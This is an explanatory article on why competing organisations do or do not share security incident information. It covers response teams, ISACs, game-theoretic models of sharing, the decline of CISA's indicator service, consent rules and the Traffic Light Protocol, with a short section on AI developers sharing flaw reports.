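# Consent-based sharing of security incident information among competing organisations

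## What a shared response team does

A shared response team handles security incidents for several separate organisations or coordinates their responses. Specialists usually call it a CSIRT (Computer Security Incident Response Team) or a CERT (Computer Emergency Response Team). It may serve the departments of one government or companies that compete for the same customers.

Suppose a bank discovers an intruder in its systems. After two days, its staff work out that the intruder got in through a flaw in the software that business customers use to send the bank their payroll files. Four rival banks run the same software. The intruder may already be inside one of them, and the first bank has the information that would let the other four find out.

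The case for telling them is simple. The UK Government's *Cyber-threat intelligence information sharing guide* (2021), written for the financial sector, starts from the point that an attacker with the means and motive to hit one organisation is logically also a threat to its peers. The European Union's *Measures for a high common level of cybersecurity* (2023), the regulation that governs the response team for the EU's own institutions, rests on the same reasoning: many attacks belong to wider campaigns against a group, so details from one victim can help the others detect or block the next attempt. Deciding what the bank should tell, to whom and on what terms is harder, and depends partly on the kind of fact it holds.

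### Incidents, vulnerabilities, indicators and near misses

The NIS2 Directive, the European Union's main cybersecurity law, defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of the services that computer systems offer. The theft of the payroll files is an incident because it breaks their confidentiality. The definition does not require an attacker, so a botched update that takes down the bank's payment service for a morning would also qualify.

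Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), by contrast, an incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" a system or its information without lawful authority. An intrusion that is about to succeed therefore counts, but the bank's own botched update probably does not, since nobody acted without authority.

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as the flaw in the file-transfer software. The EU's definition covers flaws in products and services. The American definition also covers processes and procedures, so a help desk that resets passwords over the phone without checking who is calling has a vulnerability. A vulnerability can exist for years without an incident, and someone can describe it without mentioning any victim, so it is easier to share than the story of a break-in.

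A threat indicator is evidence that others can use to recognise the same attacker. The UK Government's guide lists internet addresses, domain names and file hashes among the usual examples (a hash is a short string, computed from a file, that identifies it). In the bank's case, the address the intruder connected from is an indicator, and each rival can search its own logs for it in minutes. The US legal term "cyber threat indicator" is much broader and includes the method of attack, the vulnerability itself and the harm the incident caused, including a description of the stolen information. A company that agrees to share "indicators" in this sense may be agreeing to share much more than a list of addresses.

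A near miss, in the EU's definition, is an event that could have done the same damage as an incident but that somebody prevented, or that simply did not come about. Say the intruder also tried one of the four rivals, and a firewall rule that the rival had written for some other purpose blocked the attempt. The rival lost nothing. It does, however, know something that the first bank does not, namely what stopped the attack. (Under the American wording, some near misses of this kind would count as incidents, because imminent jeopardy is enough.)

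### From intake to closure

According to *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management* (2025), guidance on handling incidents has traditionally addressed single organisations preparing for their own incidents. ISO/IEC's international standard for joint handling, *Information security incident management* (2024), divides the work into five phases: plan and prepare, detect and report, assess and decide, respond, and learn lessons. Within a shared response team, a case passes through roughly six steps.

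The team first has to receive the report. The *CSIRT Services Framework*, a catalogue of such teams' services from the international Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), ranks this as a team's most important task. Reports arrive in many formats and from many sources, including automatic systems. The bank might send the intruder's address, the version of the software and the time of the first suspicious download.

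A team member then triages the report, deciding whether it describes an incident that needs work or a false alarm, and how urgent it is. The NIS2 Directive allows national teams to rank their tasks by risk. Most teams would rank the theft of files through a product that five banks use near the top.

The team then analyses the incident to establish what harm it has done or could do and to find its root cause. FIRST's framework describes detailed analysis as complex and slow, and calls for only as much detail as the incident's impact justifies. In its outline of the framework, CERT.br (2019), Brazil's national team, lists examining the intruder's tools and other forensic evidence as a separate service. The team can start coordinating the response before the analysis is finished.

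When a team warns the others, it has to trade speed against accuracy. According to the UK Government's guide, information about an attack is most valuable when the victim shares it immediately, but information shared too soon may be wrong. The team could ease this trade-off, though not remove it, by sending out the intruder's address and the name of the software within the hour and following up with the root cause once it is sure. Some teams can do more than advise. CERT-EU, the team for the EU's institutions, can issue a "call for action" that sets out urgent security measures and a deadline, and each institution concerned must then inform CERT-EU how it applied them.

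A shared response team coordinates, which a single organisation cannot do for itself. The bank needs a repair from the software's maker, the maker needs technical details from the bank, the four rivals need to know which versions are unsafe, and the police may want everyone to leave the evidence alone. ISO/IEC's standard gives four principles for this situation: timeliness, clear roles and responsibilities, a common understanding, and confidentiality. The team's level of involvement varies. *The Sector CSIRT Framework* (Novak, Mcintire and colleagues, 2021), a guide from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, allows for teams that respond in depth and for teams that only coordinate.

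Finally, the team records what happened and which repair worked, and passes on the lessons. CERT-EU, for example, supplies anonymised information about major incidents for a yearly report to the European Parliament and the Council. For the five banks, one page might be enough if it lists the unsafe versions and the setting that blocked the intruder at the bank with the near miss.

### Who runs such teams, and who pays

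A national team serves a whole country. The NIS2 Directive requires every EU member state to designate at least one and ensure it has adequate resources. The U.S. Code places the national cybersecurity and communications integration center inside the Department of Homeland Security, so federal taxpayers fund it.

A sector team does similar work for one part of an economy, such as energy or finance. *Sectoral CSIRT Capabilities* (2020), by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, reports that a large majority of EU countries kept sector specialists inside the national team instead of having dedicated sector teams. Novak and colleagues point out that some bodies do a sector team's job under a different name, calling themselves Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs).

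The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves state and local governments in the United States, is one of these. Like any ISAC, it shares threat information, but it also runs a security operations centre and helps members respond to attacks. Its recent history shows how much it depends on funding. Federal money supported it from 2005, and its more than 18,000 members paid nothing. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then ended a $10 million partnership with the centre's parent organisation, and the funding ran out in September 2025. Route Fifty's *'It's not over'* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the centre had moved to paid membership and signed up about 3,000 individual government organisations. Another 24 states and territories had bought some form of membership or were completing the purchase. The 3,000 are about a sixth of the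 old number, although the state memberships cover further agencies. The centre offers small governments a free first year and gives non-payers free access to its data, but in early 2026 it had not decided how much help non-payers would get during an attack.

An ISAC is usually a membership body through which firms in one sector exchange security information. The financial sector's is FS-ISAC, whose members include banks, insurers, exchanges and payment companies. Its members pay fees based on their industry and size, and those that pay more get more. In 2025, a firm in the lowest tier received one login to the intelligence-sharing tool, a firm in the highest tier received unlimited logins, and only firms in the top four tiers could join the monthly meeting of security chiefs. Australia's CI-ISAC, for operators of critical infrastructure, also charges by size, from $1,500 to $45,000 for 2026,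 but gives all its members the same core services.

The last type, such as CERT-EU, serves a fixed group of institutions that are legally separate but closely connected. CERT-EU's mission is to help the EU's institutions, bodies and agencies prevent, detect and recover from incidents. It also acts as their hub for exchanging information, subject to rules on what it may pass on. A dedicated line in the European Commission's budget covers most of its work. Bodies with funding outside the EU's administrative budget pay an annual contribution in proportion to the cost of the services, and CERT-EU charges separately for extras such as round-the-clock network monitoring.

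How a team is funded probably affects what organisations are willing to tell it. An ISAC depends on fees from the same firms whose incidents it hears about, so it has a strong reason to be discreet but little reason to press a large member for an answer. A national team doesn't depend on these fees, but the NIS2 Directive permits member states to set up the team within the authority that supervises the companies. A bank might then hesitate to ask for help from a team that is part of its regulator.

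### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief of May 2026, distinguishes the three terms in its title, which people often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its members signed their own sharing agreement in March 2025. The distinctions apply unchanged to banks.

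| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously | After an event that meets set criteria, within a deadline | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | From the company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Obligation | Mostly voluntary | Mostly a legal duty | The affected company usually leads |
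| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containment and repair |
| In the bank's case | The five banks compare notes on the intruder | The bank notifies the authorities | The bank's staff shut the intruder out and restore its systems |

Sharing depends on reciprocity. *Sharing Cyber Security Information* (Luiijf and Kernkamp, 2015), a guide to Dutch practice, calculates that in a group of *k* members, an organisation that shares one item can receive *k* − 1 items in return. Each of the five banks could therefore receive four items for one. This holds only if every member contributes, which a voluntary scheme does not guarantee. Reporting does not depend on reciprocity, because the company must report whether or not it receives anything in return.

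The Forum draws three practical warnings from the distinction. The first is that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. An authority can collect a thousand notifications and have nobody free to act on them. The second is that a deadline set on the assumption that the company already knows the root cause will produce unreliable reports. The third is that companies will share less if taking part in a sharing group can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. This last warning is plausible, but it comes from companies that would have to file the reports and have an interest in keeping the duty narrow.

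The same office often carries out all three activities. CERT-EU receives compulsory warnings of significant incidents, circulates information among EU institutions and coordinates the response. National teams under the NIS2 Directive may receive both mandatory notifications and voluntary reports of near misses from companies. Anyone reporting to such a team therefore needs to know whether it is receiving the report in confidence or as a legal filing, since the same email could be either.

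### The parties to an incident

The phrase "the bank reported it" usually covers several parties. A night-shift analyst noticed an odd download and is the one who might lose their job over it. The bank is the reporter because it submitted the report, and it is also an affected organisation because it suffered the incident. The response team is the first recipient, and the four rivals become recipients if the team passes anything on to them.

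Different parties can easily hold these roles. If the company that hosts the bank's servers spots the intruder first and alerts the team, that company is the reporter, and the bank may learn of its own incident from a stranger. The business customers whose payroll files the intruder copied are also affected organisations, though nobody has consulted them. If an outside researcher finds the flaw before any attacker does, there is a reporter and a vulnerability but no incident, and the software's maker has the most at stake. In that case, the NIS2 Directive requires each member state to appoint one of its teams as a trusted intermediary, which mediates between the finder and the maker at the request of either. It contacts the companies concerned, helps the finder, and negotiates when the flaw will become public.

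Each party wants something different from the team, and the team cannot satisfy them all by improvising. Before it warns the four rivals, it has to know whether it needs consent from the bank, from the customers whose files the intruder took, or from both. It also has to know who needs the details, since an engineer at a rival bank can use them to fix the vulnerability, but a sales director could use them to win over the victim's clients. It needs a test of how serious an event must be before the bank has to notify anyone or the team has to act. Finally, it has to judge who could be identified, because even if a warning contains no names, a rival may be able to guess which bank it came from or which analyst spoke up.

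## Why competitors withhold incidents, and when sharing pays

The bank that found the intruder could warn its four rivals with a single email. All four would probably benefit, but the bank would bear nearly all the cost.

### What a report costs, and who gains

Companies tend to worry most about their reputation. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) cites a 2002 report in which IT executives feared the effect of breaches on customers' confidence more than the direct financial damage. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) cites two studies that found a drop in companies' market value after they announced a breach. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) describes one of these studies more cautiously, as showing a significant drop for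 some breaches. Both studies looked at public announcements. A confidential report to a response team does this damage only if it leaks, so a company's expected loss from sharing is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance of a leak.

Shared information can leak. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two cases at CERT, the US government-sponsored reporting centre. In January 2003 a security company, Next Generation Software Services, cut its ties with CERT, claiming that the centre had told third parties, including some potential competitors, about vulnerabilities the company had reported. Around the same time, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list.

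Companies also fear that they will be held liable for information they shared in good faith, and that outsiders will use freedom-of-information law to obtain what they told the government. An incident report may also prompt an investigation if the bank's supervisor sees it.

The report itself can also reveal secrets. To be useful, the bank's warning has to name the software and explain how the intruder got in. A rival could infer from it how the bank has set up its systems and how long its staff took to notice the intrusion.

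Finally, the warning helps competitors. Without it, the intruder might also rob a rival, and some of the rival's customers might move to the first bank. Naghizadeh and Liu point out that a firm that knows how to stop an attack may keep the method to itself for this reason. Another deterrent they mention is the staff time needed to write each report.

Most of the value of the bank's report goes to its four rivals, their customers and the maker of the software, because the bank has already found its intruder. The response team may still help the bank clean up, and Gal-Or and Ghose suggest that reporting can signal to customers that a company takes security seriously.

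### Two models of rival firms

Gordon and colleagues asked whether two firms would share security information if sharing carried no risk of embarrassment or competitive harm. They assumed that a breach costs a firm the same amount whether or not the other firm also suffers one, and that neither firm profits from the other's breach. Each firm chooses its security spending to minimise the sum of that spending and its expected loss from a breach. If one firm shares information, part of its security spending also protects the other.

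To illustrate the result with one of their formulas, suppose a breach costs 100 and the chance of one is 1/((*x* + 1)(*y* + 1)), where *x* is the firm's own spending and *y* is the part of the other firm's spending that reaches it through sharing.

| | Each firm's spending | Chance of a breach | Each firm's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm shares | 9 | 10% | 19 |
| Both share three-quarters | 4 | 5% | 9 |

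Both firms are much better off when they share. But suppose one stops sharing while the other continues. The firm that still shares now receives nothing, so it goes back to spending 9, and its cost rises to 19. Because that spending gives it more to pass on, the silent firm's cost drops from 9 to about 6.2. The firm that still shares will presumably stop too, which returns both firms to a cost of 19.

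Gordon and colleagues proved more generally that if firms can choose how much to share, they share nothing in equilibrium. The model contains no leaks, lawsuits or lost customers, so free-riding alone is enough to stop the sharing.

They also found that enforced sharing always lowers each firm's total cost but does not always make it safer. With a different formula, a firm that receives shared information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm's total cost still falls because it saves more on security than it loses in expected damage, but its customers might object because their data is slightly less safe.

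The remedy they analysed is to charge each member for the others' actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy equal to what those losses would average if every member behaved ideally. Each firm would then care about the others' breaches as much as its own. But to set the subsidy, the sharing body would have to know each member's potential losses and how that member's spending affects its risk. The five banks seem unlikely to hand over those figures or agree to pay for each other's losses.

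Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms sell similar products. Each decides how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then both set their prices. Sharing more increases a firm's risk of a leak, which drives away some of its customers. It also makes the rival more attractive, because customers trust a company more when they know a competitor is helping it with security.

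In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, the reason to share incident information is that it strengthens a rival's demand, although this looks like a second reason to withhold it. A rival with stronger demand charges more, which lets the firm that shared raise its own price. Both firms gain from the weaker price competition, and they gain most when customers can easily switch between them. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore conclude that firms in more competitive industries may share more. Larger firms also share more in the model because they benefit across more sales.

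Neither firm ever shares everything, though this follows fairly directly from an assumption that leaks become too costly as sharing approaches its maximum. If sharing doesn't increase demand for the rival's product, the firms share nothing. Sharing also becomes less attractive when it lowers the rival's cost per sale, because the rival can then cut its prices.

Which model fits an industry depends largely on whether customers notice that its companies share incident information. Gal-Or and Ghose's example is a group of technology companies, including sellers of security products, whose corporate customers might well notice. A business that sends its payroll through one of the five banks has probably never heard of the banks' sharing group, so the pessimistic model seems to fit the banks better.

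### Why repetition helps

In both models, the firms decide only once how much to share. Real sharing groups last for years, and a member that withholds information may need information from the others a month later.

Naghizadeh and Liu modelled this with security spending fixed, so that each firm decides only whether to disclose its information fully. They assumed that a firm always loses more by disclosing than it gains, but that every firm does better if all disclose than if none do. This is an *n*-person prisoner's dilemma. If the firms play once, none discloses, but if they play repeatedly, each can make its future cooperation depend on how the others have behaved.

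For this to work, somebody has to notice when a firm hides an incident. Naghizadeh and Liu considered an outside monitor, such as a government body or a research group, that publishes its assessment of each firm. The monitor makes mistakes, but it has a better than even chance of flagging a firm that conceals something and a less than even chance of flagging an honest one. They proved that sufficiently patient firms can then come close to full disclosure.

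They proved a similar result without a monitor, for groups of more than two firms that tell each other whom they suspect. The rewards are set so that a firm's payoff does not depend on what it says about the others. The firm therefore gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth.

"Sufficiently patient" is imprecise, and Naghizadeh and Liu left open how the patience firms need depends on the accuracy of the monitoring. In a simpler game with one crude punishment, the required patience can be calculated exactly.

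### A worked example

Suppose each of a group's *n* members has one incident per period. Reporting an incident lowers the reporter's payoff by *c* and raises each other member's payoff by *b*. A member therefore receives *B* = (*n* − 1)*b* in a period when all the others report. For the five banks, let *b* be 1.25, so *B* is 5.

Suppose first that the five banks play a single round. If the other four report, a bank gets *B* − *c* by reporting and *B* by withholding. If the other four withhold, it gets −*c* by reporting and 0 by withholding. Withholding is better by *c* in both cases, so all five withhold and get nothing. If *c* is less than *B*, each bank would have been better off if all five had reported.

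Now suppose the game continues indefinitely and the group permanently expels any member it catches withholding. An expelled member gets zero from then on. The discount factor *d* is the weight a bank gives to a payoff next period compared with the same payoff now, so a bank with *d* = 0.9 values 10 next period as much as 9 now.

A bank that always reports gets *B* − *c* in every period, which is worth (*B* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) in total. If the group always detects withholding, a bank that withholds gets *B* once and then nothing. Reporting is at least as good when

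(*B* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ *B*, which simplifies to *d* ≥ *c*/*B*.

With *B* = 5 and *c* = 3, a bank needs a discount factor of at least 0.6. This isn't very demanding, but it assumes certain detection, which is unrealistic.

Suppose instead that the group catches a withholding member with probability *q* in each period. A bank that always withholds gets *B* now and has a 1 − *q* chance of still being a member in the next period, when it can do the same again. This is worth *B*/(1 − *d* + *dq*) in total. Sharing now holds only if

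(*B* − *c*)(1 − *d* + *dq*) ≥ *B*(1 − *d*).

Let *d* be 0.9 and *q* be 0.1, so that the banks are patient but catch only one in ten concealed incidents. The right-hand side is then 0.5. The left-hand side is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38 if a report costs 3, so sharing fails, and 4 × 0.19 = 0.76 if a report costs 1, so sharing holds. The two sides are equal when a report costs about 2.4.

The same condition gives the lowest detection rate that the group needs at each level of cost:

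| Cost of a report (*c*) | Lowest detection rate that sustains sharing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 44.4% |
| 4.5 | 100% |

Above 4.5, even certain detection is not enough.

This is why rules that lower the cost of a report can matter more than punishment. Permanent expulsion is already the harshest penalty in the game, and it fails when the cost is 3. Raising the detection rate to 17% would be enough, but someone would have to inspect members' systems or question their staff, which members might find more threatening than the reports themselves. Reducing the cost from 3 to 1, for example by hiding who made the report, solves the problem without extra monitoring.

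### Where the game is unrealistic

The most misleading assumption is probably that every incident costs the same to report. Suppose reports normally cost 1 and the banks share them willingly, but one bank then suffers an unusually embarrassing breach. Its future membership is worth 36 to it today. Staying silent carries a 10% risk of losing that membership, an expected loss of 3.6, so the bank will report the breach only if reporting costs less than that. Members could therefore report routine incidents reliably but never report the worst ones.

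The game also assumes that the group never accuses an honest member. If the group wrongly expels honest members at a rate of 6% per period, with the detection rate still at 10%, sharing fails even at a cost of 1, because honesty no longer offers enough protection from expulsion. Such a group can barely tell honest members from dishonest ones. Still, a group that expels members on weak evidence may do more harm than one that never expels anybody.

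Expulsion has other problems. The remaining banks lose whatever the expelled bank would have told them, so they may prefer to forgive it. A national response team that has a duty to serve all the banks may not be able to expel one. And an expelled bank doesn't lose all incident information, since it can still read public warnings and call friends at other banks.

In other respects the game is too pessimistic. Reporters in the game gain nothing from their own reports, whereas a real response team can offer help with the incident. If that help outweighs the drawbacks of reporting, the bank will report even in a single round. On the other hand, the fifth report in the game is worth as much as the first. Naghizadeh and Liu also examined a version in which reports overlap, so that each additional one adds less, as when five banks describe the same intruder.

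Finally, the condition determines when sharing can last once it exists, but sharing may not start even when the condition holds. If every bank expects the others to stay silent, silence remains an equilibrium no matter how patient they are.

### How response teams pass on a message

Even willing organisations can fail to share. Tjaden and Floodeen (2012), in *Communication Among Incident Responders*, tested this with nine volunteer response teams from seven European countries. They gave the teams five tasks, one every two or three weeks, that should each have taken no more than 15 minutes.

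For the first task, they emailed the word "Ronaldo" to two teams and asked every team that received it to forward it to another participating team. They supplied the participants' names but no contact details. In the last task, they started with one team and allowed each team to forward the message to exactly one other.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Forward a word, with no limit on recipients | All nine teams had it in under two hours |
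| Find phone numbers and encryption keys for three teams | Eight teams answered, one of them only after a reminder five days later |
| Find out whether more teams prefer water or Coca-Cola | Eight teams voted, the last after six days; only two teams sent in the result |
| Decrypt a message and pass it along a chain of three teams | Two of three chains finished, in roughly one day and two days |
| Forward a message to one team at a time | The message stopped at the third team |

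The most useful result is the contrast between the first and last tasks. In the first, teams could send the word to several others, and their mistakes did not stop it. Three teams mistakenly sent it to a non-participating organisation in the same country as the intended recipient, and that organisation forwarded it. In the last task, the message could travel only along a single line, and one team's failure to respond ended the task. The team before it sent a reminder a week later, which also went unanswered.

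This is a reason for the five banks to prefer a central team that can warn all the rivals at once, rather than a chain of personal contacts. It is also a reason to be wary of any procedure that can't continue until one person answers an email.

The experiment had only nine volunteers and ran each task once. More importantly, the messages contained nothing sensitive, so no team had a reason to hide them. Tjaden and Floodeen therefore measured how well teams coordinate when they have almost nothing to lose by reporting, and even then some teams never replied. Busy staff may have ignored a task about soft drinks even though they would have taken a real attack seriously.

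### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing is a US government service through which organisations exchange threat indicators, such as an intruder's internet address, in machine-readable form. The service began in 2016, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took it over when the agency was created in 2018. Indicators are among the least risky things to share because they need not include information about the victim, which would seem to favour such a service.

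It struggled for years, and the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, audited it repeatedly. DHS OIG (2020) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information, partly because few participants were contributing indicators, and also because of a staff shortage and delays in receiving data standards. DHS OIG (2022) again found that CISA had met the basic legal requirements but made limited progress on quality.

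The 2024 audit found that the number of participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, the lowest since 2017, according to The Record. The number of indicators fell by 93% over the same two years, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. CISA attributed part of this drop to one federal partner that had stopped sharing. The inspector general faulted CISA for doing too little to recruit and retain participants.

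Participation fell by a little over half, so the volume per participant must have fallen by more than 80%. This fits a service in which many members received information and a few supplied most of it, which is roughly what free-riding models predict. It doesn't prove that free-riding caused the decline, because poor outreach and thin staffing could have produced similar numbers. The loss of one large supplier may also reflect that supplier's circumstances more than the behaviour of the other members.

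The audits suggest that sharing depends on the benefit of a report as well as its cost, which is easy to overlook in the worked example. If the indicators that members receive are of little use, *B* is small, and even a modest cost can deter sharing. Lowering that cost will not sustain a service if nobody finds its reports worth reading.

These figures are now out of date. DHS OIG's follow-up review, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), found that CISA had again met its legal requirements and made progress since the 2024 review. But in September 2025 CISA still had no final plan for using the service after the 2015 law requiring it expired.

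### What AI developers do with flaw reports

AI developers face a version of the banks' problem. When a researcher finds wording that gets around the safeguards of one company's model, it often works on other companies' models too. The first company to receive the researcher's report could warn the rest.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found "little evidence" that developers share reports of AI flaws and incidents with competitors or make them public. They compared 12 reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They use "flaw" for any condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects.

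In their comparison, three of the four developer forms do have some process for sharing or coordinating with outside parties, but a developer could have such a process and rarely use it to warn a rival. In practice, the person who found the flaw has to submit a separate report to each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. In July 2026 they released FLARE-AI, a system for sending one report to many recipients. At that stage it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

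Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers don't pass reports on because they compete with each other. This is plausible, but a survey of reporting forms can't establish a motive or rule out private exchanges. Members of the Frontier Model Forum had signed their sharing agreement a few months before the consultations began, and messages sent under it would not appear on a public form.

An earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), gives a more favourable picture but used a different measure. It scored 16 companies on their public statements up to the end of 2024. Nine had published evidence of sharing information with other companies, and seven belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, mostly the Frontier Model Forum. A company could earn these points without showing that any particular warning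 had reached a competitor in time to be useful, while one that shared discreetly and said nothing about it would have scored zero.

### Whether sharing prevents harm

Counts of participants, indicators or reports measure only how much organisations share. There is much less evidence about whether anyone avoided an attack as a result.

Some of the evidence comes from related practices. Naghizadeh and Liu cite a 2011 study in which identity theft fell after US states required companies to notify people affected by data breaches. Those people can then watch their accounts, so the study provides little evidence about confidential warnings between rivals. Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that software makers release fixes much faster when outsiders disclose vulnerabilities. That is closer to the banks' case, since a quick fix protects everybody who runs the software. But disclosure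 puts pressure on the software maker, which makes it different from a confidential warning between competitors.

If Automated Indicator Sharing had been preventing attacks, they should have become more successful as the service declined. The inspector general did not measure whether this happened. In the passage of the 2024 audit that The Washington Times (2024) quotes, the inspector general warns only that users "may be unable" to identify and mitigate new threats.

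Gordon and colleagues called for rigorous empirical studies of sharing organisations in 2003. A direct test would compare banks that received a warning about the file-transfer software with similar banks that ran the same version but received no warning, and count how many in each group the intruder robbed. This would be difficult to run because banks that join a sharing group are probably better defended already, and few response teams would agree to withhold a warning for an experiment.

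## Consent before information is passed on

Suppose the bank is willing to tell the response team about its intruder but not to tell its four rivals. If telling the team meant telling everyone, the bank might keep quiet. The consent rule lets the bank give the team the full details and decide separately whether to share them more widely, because the team needs permission from the reporter or the affected organisation before passing anything on.

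The rule applies a principle called originator control, under which whoever supplies information decides who else may have it. In *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), whoever writes sensitive information indicates how widely it may be shared, and recipients should consult the author before giving it to third parties.

### What permission has to cover

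If a response team promises a bank that it will ask permission before passing on incident information, the two also need to agree whose permission is required. Most labelling schemes require the permission of the source, meaning whoever sent the information, while the rules for CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's institutions, require that of the affected organisation. When the bank reports its own break-in, it is both. If the company that hosts the bank's servers reports the break-in, the team would need that company's permission under most labelling schemes, but the bank's under a rule like CERT-EU's.

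They also have to agree what needs permission. The policy of CIRCL (2026), which serves private companies in Luxembourg, is to exchange all necessary information with other response teams, but no personal data without explicit authorisation. Northwave's *Information Sharing* (2024), a decision tree from a commercial incident-response company, defines confidential information much more broadly, to include anything that can affect a company's reputation or finances, such as the size of a ransom or how an attacker first got into a particular customer's systems. One team could therefore treat the flaw in the file-transfer software as routine technical information while another treats it as a client's confidential information.

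Consent to share information with one recipient does not extend to others. A bank that has been attacked may want the maker of the affected software to know everything, but a rival bank to know only the intruder's address. The Swiss reporting form described in NCSC's *How should it be reported?* makes this choice explicit for public authorities, forwarding a report to the financial supervisor or the data protection commissioner only if the reporter requests it.

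A good permission names a date or an event after which wider sharing becomes acceptable, because the bank's wish for secrecy may be strong on the first day and almost gone once all five banks have repaired the software. Neither the most common labelling scheme nor the CERT-EU rules set such a limit by default.

They also contain no procedure for withdrawing consent. Withdrawal can only affect future sharing, because the team can stop sending the warning to new recipients but cannot make a rival forget it or undo a repair. A workable agreement would let the bank stop further sharing at any time and let earlier recipients keep using what they have for their own defence.

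### Consent by label

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that show how far a recipient may pass information on. A British government centre created it in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*, and FIRST, the international forum of response teams, began to standardise it in 2015. Version 2.0 dates from August 2022, and Belgium's national centre, the CCB, was still using that version's labels in December 2025 in its *Traffic Light Protocol TLP v2.5*.

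The definitions below come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* standard. The last column applies them to a report that the bank sends to a national response team.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Effect on the bank's report |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only, such as the people at a meeting | The analyst who receives it may not show it to a colleague |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The team's analysts may work on it but may not send it to the rivals |
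| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know | The team may send it to the four rivals |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Security staff across the industry may discuss it |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A newspaper may print it |

FIRST counts four labels because it treats AMBER+STRICT as a variant of AMBER. RH-ISAC, an American retail and hospitality sharing group, counts five in its *Data Handling Policy*.

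As the AMBER row shows, the national team may warn the bank's four rivals if they need to know. AMBER allows disclosure to the recipient's clients, and the standard counts a national team's constituents, including these rivals, as its clients. This may surprise the bank, because "limited disclosure" sounds as though it would keep the report away from competitors.

AMBER+STRICT can mislead too. It limits information to the recipient's organisation, but the standard allows an "organisation" to be as broad as all the members of an information-sharing body. If the five banks belong to the same ISAC, the rivals may count as part of the recipient's organisation. To exclude them, the bank would have to add a restriction such as "ISAC staff only", which the standard permits and requires recipients to follow. The standard also makes the source responsible for ensuring that recipients understand the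 labels.

One message can carry several labels. Each label goes directly before the text it covers, and the sender can mark where that text ends. The bank could label the intruder's address GREEN and use RED for its account of the two days its staff spent looking in the wrong place. To let people use a fact without revealing its source, the bank can add the Chatham House Rule, under which participants in a meeting may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it.

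A recipient that wants to share information more widely than its label allows must get explicit permission from the source, and an unanswered email does not count. If the bank has sent a RED report and the team then discovers that a rival is under attack, the team must get the bank's permission before passing the report to the rival.

TLP is a convention, which the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) describes as "not legally binding". The document commits American agencies to follow the labels on information that others share voluntarily, except where this conflicts with law or policy. FIRST does not intend the labels to affect freedom-of-information laws, and a subpoena can compel disclosure whatever the label. A company that ignores a label mainly risks being removed from the group, unless it has signed a contract that makes the label binding.

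### Asking each time, or agreeing in advance

The bank gives consent through the label when it sends the information, so the team can act on it without calling the bank again. But the bank has to choose the label before it knows who else is in danger, and on the first evening it may believe that it is the only victim. A strict label does not harm the bank, while excessive secrecy harms others, so senders will probably choose labels that are too strict more often than too loose.

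Asking for consent case by case produces a better-informed answer, because the bank can read the proposed warning and strike out a sentence that reveals too much. With Northwave's decision tree, the responder answers questions for each item and each recipient, including whether sharing would help the victim or anyone else, whether it could cause harm, and whether the victim has given explicit informed consent. The tree also calls for a legal agreement with the victim that permits any sharing.

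Requiring consent delays sharing. In Tjaden and Floodeen's experiment with volunteer response teams, one team's failure to answer ended a task that should have taken minutes. A bank dealing with a break-in has more urgent work than approving a draft for its competitors' benefit, and its lawyers may also want to see the draft.

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has tried a third approach, consent by contract. METI's *Study Group for Promotion of Information Sharing on Damages Caused by Cyberattacks* (2023) concerned the expert organisations that help companies after an attack. They see many attacks and are well placed to connect them. However, the study group found that these organisations' non-disclosure agreements restrict what they can share, and that even non-confidential information may let someone work out who the victim was.

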